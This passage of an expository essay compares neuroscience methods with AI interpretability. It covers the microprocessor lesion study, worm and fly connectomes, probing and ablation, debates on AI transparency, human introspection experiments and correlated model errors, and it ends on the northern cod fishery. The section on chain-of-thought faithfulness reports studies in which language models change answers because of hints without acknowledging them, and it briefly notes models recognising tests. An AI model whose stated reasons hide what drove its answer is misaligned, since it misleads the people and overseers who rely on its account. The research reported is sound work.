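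Lazebnik tested understanding by whether someone could repair a system. Jonas and Kording wanted the explanation of a chip that computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its internal state or stores a result. To add two numbers, it uses a row of one-bit adders. Each adds two binary digits and any carry from the previous column, then outputs a sum digit and a new carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0, carry 1. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels, and a good method would at least lead researchers towards it.

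### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring. They took the part of the chip that contains three registers, which are small stores for numbers, and used an algorithm to group its transistors by how they were connected. One group held the transistors that retain information from one step to the next. Another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. A neuroscientist might have reported these as distinct cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups alone were also not enough to tell that the chip carries out instructions.

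Next they disabled each transistor in turn, by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. About 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that any program might use, so one that stopped only Donkey Kong is not a "Donkey Kong transistor". A game probably still drew its first picture without a given transistor because it had not yet used that transistor's job. A different set of transistors might have stopped a fourth game.

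They also measured what brain researchers call tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity changes with something in the outside world. They counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip drew a pixel, and compared the counts with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. None of the five they illustrated has any direct role in setting brightness. Their activity and the screen's brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

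When they averaged activity over whole regions, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation and carried no information about it. They then tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, which researchers often treat as a sign of influence. The test correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, the register that holds results, but during Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

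Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and reduced the activity to six underlying patterns. Two matched the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was the study's best result, because the chip does use those signals. But someone can know that a machine has a clock and a memory without knowing what it does with them.

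The methods produced true findings, false findings and accidental patterns, all of which looked like ordinary neuroscience results. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew how the chip works.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him he had taken the analogy much too far. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objects that brains vary in how they respond, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording acknowledge most of these differences, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is much smaller than a brain, has one kind of component, and does exactly the same thing every time.

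Sejnowski's objection about software is harder to answer. Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same transistors and differ only in the program held in memory. In a brain, learning changes the connections, so the parts may well be specialised for what the animal does. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* develops this point. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on the layers above can ignore it, which makes it nearly hopeless to relate single transistors to the picture on the screen. Development and learning adjust a brain gradually as a whole, which may explain why neuroscientists have found individual neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Training adjusts neural networks in a similar way, and the same methods have found many parts with a recognisable meaning in them too.

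This is a good reason to expect the methods to do better on brains and networks than on the chip, but it doesn't help a researcher tell a real finding from an accidental one. The philosophical review *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) also points out that people can understand a computer one layer at a time because its designers kept the layers apart. Evolution often reuses one part for several purposes, so a brain may not divide up so neatly.

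Jonas and Kording concede a different objection, that better experiments would have told them more. If the chip had run a program that only added numbers, the essential transistors would have been those needed for adding. They used whole games because nobody can make an animal's brain perform a single operation repeatedly. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that chips contain adders can search for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but no theory of which structures do which jobs. The experiment therefore shows that a complete record, analysed with standard methods and no good hypothesis, was not enough to explain the chip, but it does not prove that nobody could work out the chip from the outside.

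### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm a millimetre long. Its more common sex, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a complete map of the connections between these neurons, known as a connectome, which they had traced by hand through thousands of electron microscope images.

The map has been very useful for working out simple behaviours. A worm backs away when touched on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to find candidate routes from the touch-sensing neurons to the muscles, then killed neurons along these routes with a laser to see which ones mattered. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used the map to calculate which neurons the worm would need to control its muscles, and correctly predicted that these included PDB, a neuron nobody had linked to movement.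 When they killed PDB, the worm's large bends lost much of their usual bias towards one side.

The map does not show how strong each connection is, and often does not show whether a signal excites or quietens the next neuron. It also leaves out the chemicals a neuron releases into the surrounding tissue, which can affect neurons it does not touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some signals travelled outside the mapped connections. The measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

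A biologist can use the map of the worm's nervous system to suggest which neurons take part in a reflex, but cannot predict from the map alone what a worm will do next. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues built a simulated worm that moves towards food in a zigzag, but they had to adjust the connection strengths until the simulated neurons behaved like recorded ones.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that even in small nervous systems, many different patterns of connections can perform the same function. A more accurate map of one animal would therefore still show only one way of producing a behaviour, and researchers would have to find out which features of the wiring the behaviour depends on.

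### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model based on very simple assumptions. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many contact points the map shows between the two neurons. Whether it excites or inhibits the second neuron depends on which chemical the first probably releases.

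When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis for feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in between would respond to sugar and which were necessary for feeding to start, and experiments on real flies largely confirmed these predictions. This accuracy is impressive for a model that treats all neurons as identical and leaves out the slower chemical signals that matter in the worm. But the model was successful for feeding and for grooming the antennae, where a particular sensation reliably triggers a particular movement, so the results are weaker evidence that it would work for behaviour that depends on hunger, memory or what the fly was doing before.

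Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the connections of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect movement in videos, and let the training set the unknown properties of the cells. The trained network's predictions of how the real cell types respond to light and motion agreed with 26 earlier studies. This method required both the map and a correct idea of what the circuit is for, the kind of theory Jonas and Kording lacked.

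In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar investigated how far a map of neural connections determines activity. They simulated pairs of networks with the same connections but different cell properties, and found that the two could often behave quite differently. Recording from a small number of neurons removed much of the uncertainty. Maps have also become more complete. Later that year another group released one that covers both a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

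Other researchers train a large network directly on brain recordings instead of mapping the wiring. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, discuss one such model of the mouse visual cortex, which predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images. The model also captured some information about cell types and connections. But they warn that such a model could replace one opaque system with another of comparable complexity.

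According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated orbits that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to give the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of data. A model of a brain could likewise predict recordings well and still be a poor guide to how the brain works.

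### Probing and ablation

Researchers who study artificial networks use many of the same methods. In probing, they try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, registers whether a film review is favourable. They feed it many reviews and record the activity at one stage of the calculation, which in the standard version is a list of 768 numbers, h₁ to h₇₆₈. Then they fit a simple formula:

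score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

Researchers choose the formula's weights w and constant b so that favourable reviews score above zero and unfavourable ones below. If the formula also works on reviews it was not fitted to, the activity contains information about whether a review is favourable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as essentially the method brain researchers use to work out what a person is looking at from patterns in a scan.

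Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion. Researchers switch off part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero, then run the same input again and see what changes. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains why brain research needs both scans and lesion studies. A scan shows which regions are active during a task, but damage from a stroke can show which ones are necessary for it.

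The chip experiments suggest how probes and ablations can mislead. A successful probe, like a transistor tuned to brightness, may reflect information that is present but that the network doesn't use. If an ablation stops one behaviour, the removed part may do some general job that the behaviour needed, as with the Donkey Kong transistors.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the photographs. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and testing 1,000 of them with a threshold that random noise passes 5% of the time should produce about 50 false positives. The apparent activity disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

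*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from artificial networks. Several popular methods, including probing and sparse autoencoders (which try to split a network's activity into meaningful features), have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained, so the explanations cannot describe mechanisms learned in training.

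The paper also proposes a remedy and tries it on probes. Researchers run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and count how many do at least as well as the trained network. If k out of B copies do, the p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the result, is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 100 random copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

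For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. A third test used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia, a small language model. Much of this information was already readable from the model's representations of words before any further processing. The later layers added a little, and by the end the trained model did clearly better than copies whose later layers were random.

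A random network can contain information about film reviews because each word enters as its own list of numbers, and random calculations scramble the lists without erasing the differences between them. A probe can then learn that the numbers "awful" produces tend to come from bad reviews. The probe detects information that is there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to judge reviews. Comparison with random copies guards against that mistake, but it doesn't show that probes are useless.

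Even with this comparison, ablation can support conflicting explanations of the same network. For example, a tiny network could have an input of 0 or 1 and two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. One researcher could remove B and report that the network works through A, while another could remove A and report that it works through B. Both simplified networks would give the correct output for every input.

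A better experiment is to keep the input at 0 and force A to 1. The output becomes 1, so A does affect it. Forcing B to 1 has the same effect, so the correct explanation includes both. This is easy because the network has only two internal units and the right experiment is obvious. In a large network, other parts may take over only for certain inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which experiments would reveal them.

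### Five principles for finding a mechanism

A group at Georgia Tech and McGill University has set out what researchers should establish before they say they have found a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles, most of which they illustrate with experiments on animals or people:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons or large groups, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read details of a task from the activity of many neurons after they had left out the neurons that individually responded to those details.
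2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. When people look at objects, much of their visual system carries information about what kind of object it is, but only some of that activity predicts how they will classify it.
3. Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does. If researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect does not reveal what the silenced region does.
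4. Find out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced an area that prepares movements in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover in time, which suggests that each half can restore the other.
5. Check what stays the same under other conditions, and reconsider the original choice in that light. In language models, the procedure for a task can stay much the same as training continues, even while different parts come to carry it out.

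They add that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. A single study need not cover all five principles.

These principles would have prevented most of the mistaken conclusions about the chip. The second rules out reading a purpose into the transistors tuned to brightness, and the third rules it out for the Donkey Kong transistors. The principles are less useful for finding the correct account. To follow the third, researchers must propose what operation a part performs and predict what else should change if they are right. But someone who had never heard of binary addition would be unlikely to propose that a group of transistors is an adder.

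### What complete access adds

A neural network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Researchers can record every value in the network, change any one of them exactly, put it back and run the same input again. A neuroscientist who damages a finch's brain cannot undo the damage and repeat the experiment. Researchers also cannot build a hundred finches with normal anatomy and random connections, which the test against random networks would require. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) therefore suggests that brain researchers try out their methods on artificial networks first.

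AI researchers can also give a network thousands of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as a single word. This avoids one of the limits that Jonas and Kording accepted and comes closer to isolating one operation. The network may not use a separate part for that operation, but the results of an ablation are easier to interpret.

Access of this kind lets researchers quickly test a proposed explanation and reject it if it is wrong, but it helps them less in coming up with one. Jonas and Kording could record and alter every transistor and simulate the chip perfectly from its wiring. That would not count as understanding under the definition in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which requires a faithful summary much shorter than a simulation of the whole system. Anyone who has a network's weights already has the simulation. The Alignment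 Research Center had all the weights of its 432-weight network and still could not explain most of it.

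## Trusting people without seeing inside their brains

Nobody has mapped a whole human brain, and the worm research suggests that an employer would learn little about a job applicant from a map alone. Courts, hospitals and banks check people's qualifications and ask for their reasons, but let them make serious decisions without examining their brains. Some philosophers conclude that AI should not have to meet a stricter standard.

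### The double-standard argument

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan gave the best-known version of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Among other things, they criticized a 2018 report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee opposed deploying any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. It accepted that this requirement might delay some uses of neural networks.

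The argument against such rules has roughly these steps:

1. People are opaque too. The reasons they give often do not describe the process that produced their decision.
2. We accept those reasons anyway, even from judges and officials.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind.
4. How much transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision.
5. So AI should not have to be more transparent than a person making the same decision.

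The third step relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use physics and chemistry. From the design stance, we use how the thing is designed to work, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims and work out what such an agent would do. For example, someone playing against a chess program expects it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win.

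People normally explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, an approach called the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night because she spent too much the week before and is saving for a house. A complete description of her brain would be far longer and would not help her friends understand why she stayed in. They think AI systems should offer the kind of explanation Mary's friends would understand. A car insurer's system could tell a driver that her night-time trips raised her predicted risk, or that she would have got the cheapest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

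They support a legal right to explanations. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments which suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They argue that people apply this double standard because we wrongly believe we understand how others decide.

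### How well people explain their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments on whether people know what influences them. In one, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

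In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Students gave other reasons for their answers, for example that their mother used Tide. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, many more students reported an effect than could have been affected, so even the correct reports may have been guesses.

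People also named influences that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while somebody ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise did not detectably change how the students rated the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also found that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different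 from whether they can observe themselves making it. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on another person's stated reasons to learn what caused a decision, such as a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether her accent affected the outcome.

A later experiment showed that individual people can give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of each person's 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

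People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Most people gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so they still remembered some of their real reasons.

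The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the swap was between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The choices in these experiments were unimportant, and a judge who spends a week on a ruling may know her reasons better than the participants knew theirs. The experiments show that a sincere, detailed explanation can be false, but they don't measure how often professionals give such explanations. They still support the first step of the argument, that people are opaque too.

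### How often language models mention what changed their answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is accurate much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by adding something that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate varied a lot with the hint:

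| What the hint told the model | Runs in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

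Rates also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size made little difference. Some unacknowledged cases may be coincidences, because a model that is unsure of its answer can change it for other reasons and happen to pick the one in the hint.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In a cruder keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

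The results depend heavily on the method. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and thinks the rate was higher partly because his hints were more explicit. His companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases and gets rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

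There are also signs that models can improve. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give attributes particular weights when making choices. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, even for some decisions it had not covered.

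The tests are too different to compare the models' 70% with the performance of Nisbett and Wilson's students, although the models' figure looks better. A sentence about a Stanford professor is much easier to notice than the position of a pair of stockings. It is fair to say that nobody has shown models to be worse than people at explaining themselves. But if both are this unreliable, people's explanations cannot be the main reason we trust people, and explaining itself as well as people do would not make AI equally trustworthy.

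### When a stricter standard for AI might be justified

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues by describing two situations in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

One is when the explanation that matters concerns a system's design. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 MAX and software pushed its nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That is true but not much use to an engineer, who needs to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can matter for people too. For example, when some patients shout obscenities, a neurological disorder is a better explanation than a wish to insult people. But engineers can usually inspect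 and change software much more easily than doctors can brains, so engineers are more responsible for how software works.

The other situation arises when nobody can translate what a system relies on into beliefs. A network that recognises dogs might use a combination of pixel values such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅.

The network's computation does not correspond to a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A simpler explanation might sound like a belief, but nobody could check whether it matched the computation. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance does not work for such systems, and that people have to rely on explanations of how the systems are designed instead.

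The crash is a good reason to demand design explanations where engineers can provide them. It is a less helpful example for neural networks, because people wrote the aircraft's software and could read it, while even the 432-weight network remains mostly unexplained. If a dog recogniser is also mostly unexplained, demanding a design explanation may amount to banning it.

The intentional stance is also more useful for a language model than for a dog recogniser, because a language model's outputs are sentences that people can interpret. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to find beliefs and desires in a model's internal activity are too fragile, and that researchers should base claims about these on the model's behaviour. This fits Dennett's view that ascribing a belief to a system is justified by how well it predicts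 what the system does. But a model that gives one reason and acts on another is hard to predict from its stated reasons, whether or not it has beliefs.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is at least as transparent as people. He denies that this settles whether we should trust AI, because people's hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas developers train AI systems on very different data, for different purposes, and replace them quickly.

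Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that pursues its instructions so literally that it turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. His example of discrimination is easier to apply to current systems. People are racist in fairly predictable ways, and courts and employers know some of the signs, but an AI system might discriminate in a new way that nobody knows to look for.

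It is hard to call human decision-making "safe" when people have started so many wars. Hill's point is stronger if it concerns familiarity, since we know roughly which bad decisions people make and can guard against them. He would also apply the same rule to humans, and would not let a new kind of human make our decisions if their minds varied and changed as much as AI systems do.

### Judging AI by how well we can predict it

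The 2026 position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* goes further than Zerilli and colleagues. It argues that no science has achieved mechanistic understanding of any biological system as complex as these models, and that asking for it from AI reflects "human exceptionalism". Its examples include lithium, anaesthetics, and the people we give important jobs based on their behaviour.

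The paper proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, which would compare methods of interpreting a model by how accurate their predictions are. It would be open to any method, whether it uses the model's internal activity or only its behaviour. The methods would be tested in four settings of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which would test whether a method developed on one model also works on another.

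A pilot study used two sets of questions and Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with about two billion weights. It measured errors with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An 80% prediction scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, or 0.5 in a version that adds the squared gaps for both outcomes. On unfamiliar data, a simple probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance, while predictions from the model's behaviour scored 0.104.

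This is a useful warning that a probe that works on familiar questions may fail on others. It is weak evidence about mechanistic understanding, because the pilot tested one small model and even a successful probe does not reveal a mechanism. A low score can also be easy to get if the outcome is nearly always the same. For example, if a model gets 90% of hard questions wrong, someone who always predicts a 90% chance of error scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular question.

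The position paper also argues that brains and language models are alike. It cites a correlation of 0.79 between them in tasks that involve predicting the next word. In its own experiments, models with less room to write out their reasoning got worse at problems that combine several steps, but not at recognising patterns. People with too much to keep in mind at once have similar trouble. These similarities would matter to the argument if they made the models' failures as familiar as people's, but models could resemble brains in both respects and still make mistakes that no person would.

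*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that tests of behaviour show what a model does but not how or why. It says claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and concludes that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. Both papers therefore argue that interpretability methods should make predictions that could turn out wrong, but they disagree about whether tests of behaviour are enough in the meantime.

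### What else makes people trustworthy

A hospital that hires a surgeon relies on much more than her explanations, including many things so ordinary that nobody writes them down.

Some of our trust in other people comes from shared biology. A dermatologist who can recognise a tumour in one clinic can almost certainly do so in another with a different camera. The AI systems that detected COVID-19 on X-rays often failed after a similar change. People can also use themselves as a guide to others, since they know what it is like to be tired, distracted or afraid of looking foolish. A model trained on human writing resembles people in some ways, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

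People have also had thousands of years to learn how other people fail. Airlines limit pilots' working hours because tired pilots make mistakes. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and banks require two signatures on large payments. Each rule addresses a known weakness, and people could write it without a theory of the brain. People are quickly gaining experience with AI, but some of it goes out of date whenever a developer releases a new model.

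Training and licensing rely on the same background knowledge. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a tiny share of what can happen on a road. It does not check whether a candidate would recognise a cyclist carrying a surfboard, because anyone who can pass the rest of the test would. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human tests are calibrated for people and may measure something else when an AI system takes them. So the same mark on a medical exam is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a student's. Some models can also recognise when researchers are testing them, which can weaken the evidence further.

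A person can also be held responsible. Rannisto and Turunen argue in *We are all black boxes* that transparency among people is social, because people can ask each other for reasons, challenge the answers and get decisions changed. When a Finnish bank's automated system refused Turunen a car loan, he called customer service. The employee could only read a script saying that the machine had made an overall assessment using data. An unhelpful human loan officer might have been no more honest, but Turunen could have argued with them or asked for their manager. Giving a reason can also influence what a person does next. A manager who says she promoted someone for their sales figures will find it awkward to ignore sales figures in the next promotion.

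Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need the threat of punishment because, unlike people, they have no motives to behave badly. But the companies that build and sell AI have such motives, and the law can make them pay for harm. Liability is probably the easiest of these supports to extend to AI, but it works only if the injured person can find out that the system made a mistake, which is difficult when nobody can explain its decision.

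We treat people differently from AI partly because of privacy, which is a separate issue from reliability. Günther and Kasirzadeh note that people have a right to privacy, which may protect them from intrusive inspection. An employer who could read applicants' brains would still have a good reason not to, and that reason does not apply to inspecting a neural network.

### One mistake in millions of copies

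Different people tend to make different mistakes, which is why second opinions are useful. Suppose each of two doctors misdiagnoses 5% of patients. If p is this error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same patient is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong for 0.25% of patients. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong for about 2.6%. If they always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1), both are wrong for 5%, and the second opinion adds nothing. Two copies of the same AI model may be close to this last case, although they can still disagree because their answers vary randomly and people describe the same patient differently.

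Copying a model also changes how harm is distributed. Suppose 1,000 patients across a country have an unusual form of a disease, and each sees a different doctor who has a 10% chance of missing it. The doctors will miss about 100 cases, usually between 80 and 120. If every hospital instead uses the same model, which has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise this form at all, the expected number of missed cases is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

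The 1,000 missed cases could also be harder to discover. When some doctors miss a disease and others recognise it, the correct diagnoses help expose the mistakes. If every hospital gets the same wrong answer, there may be no correct diagnosis to compare it with. But once somebody finds the error, the developer may be able to correct every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of doctors.

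Other Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had the same software that was involved in the Lion Air crash, and less than five months later another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet until Boeing had changed the software.

People's errors are often correlated too. Cardiologists across the United States prescribed encainide and flecainide because they shared a mistaken theory, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mostly favoured the same end of the table. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The hints in Young's experiment influenced all 12 models, which came from nine companies and research groups. On average, the hints changed between 20% and 45% of each model's answers to the wrong answer they suggested.

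Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They answered that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for strict standards whether a person or a machine decides. But a supreme court publishes its rulings and lawyers study them, whereas few people compare the millions of separate decisions made by a model used in every hospital. By Zerilli and colleagues' principle, a widely copied model should meet a stricter standard than a single doctor, because a flaw in it can harm many more patients. To check such a model's diagnosis, a hospital would learn more from a biopsy, or from a doctor who has not seen the model's answer, than from a second copy of the model.

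## The northern cod fishery: managing an ecosystem that is only partly understood

People who manage a fishery have to estimate how many fish there are and how quickly they multiply, and then decide how many the boats may take. They can't check their estimates by counting all the fish, as a doctor can check a diagnosis with a biopsy. Canada managed the cod off Newfoundland this way, with professional scientists and a rule that looked cautious, and the cod population still collapsed.

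### How a catch limit works

The simplest model of a fishery uses three quantities. B is the stock, the total weight of fish in the population. K is the ceiling, the largest stock that the food and space can support. r is the yearly growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Each year the stock grows by

rB(1 − B/K).

A stock adds little when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is near its ceiling, because the fish compete for food. Growth is greatest when B is half of K, and then equals rK/4. In theory, a fleet can catch that much every year indefinitely.

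With r = 0.3 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes, the limit is 75,000 tonnes a year. If r is actually 0.2, the limit is 50,000 tonnes, and a fleet that takes 75,000 removes at least 25,000 tonnes a year more than the fish replace. A stock that starts at 500,000 tonnes would be gone in about 14 years. The boats could land their full 75,000 tonnes until near the end, so managers would get little warning from the landings.

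Taking a fixed share of the stock is safer, because the catch then falls as the stock does. If r is 0.3, the best share is 15%. If r is really 0.2, a fleet taking 15% reduces the stock to 250,000 tonnes but can still catch 37,500 tonnes a year. But managers can apply this rule only if they know how many fish there are. If the stock is half as large as they think, the fleet is really taking 30%, and a stock with an r of 0.2 cannot survive that.

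Canada used a rule of this kind for northern cod. From 1984 it aimed to take about 16% of the fish large enough to catch, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for the Canadian parliament.

### How Canada overestimated the cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, boats caught about 250,000 tonnes a year without obvious harm. European trawlers then helped raise the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock shrank so much that boats caught only 139,000 tonnes in 1978. By then Canada had taken control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants, and in 1982 a government task force projected that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but it never came close. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*,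 Walters and Maguire (1996) identify optimistic forecasts like this one as one way that scientific errors lead to overfishing, because such forecasts encourage people to build too many boats.

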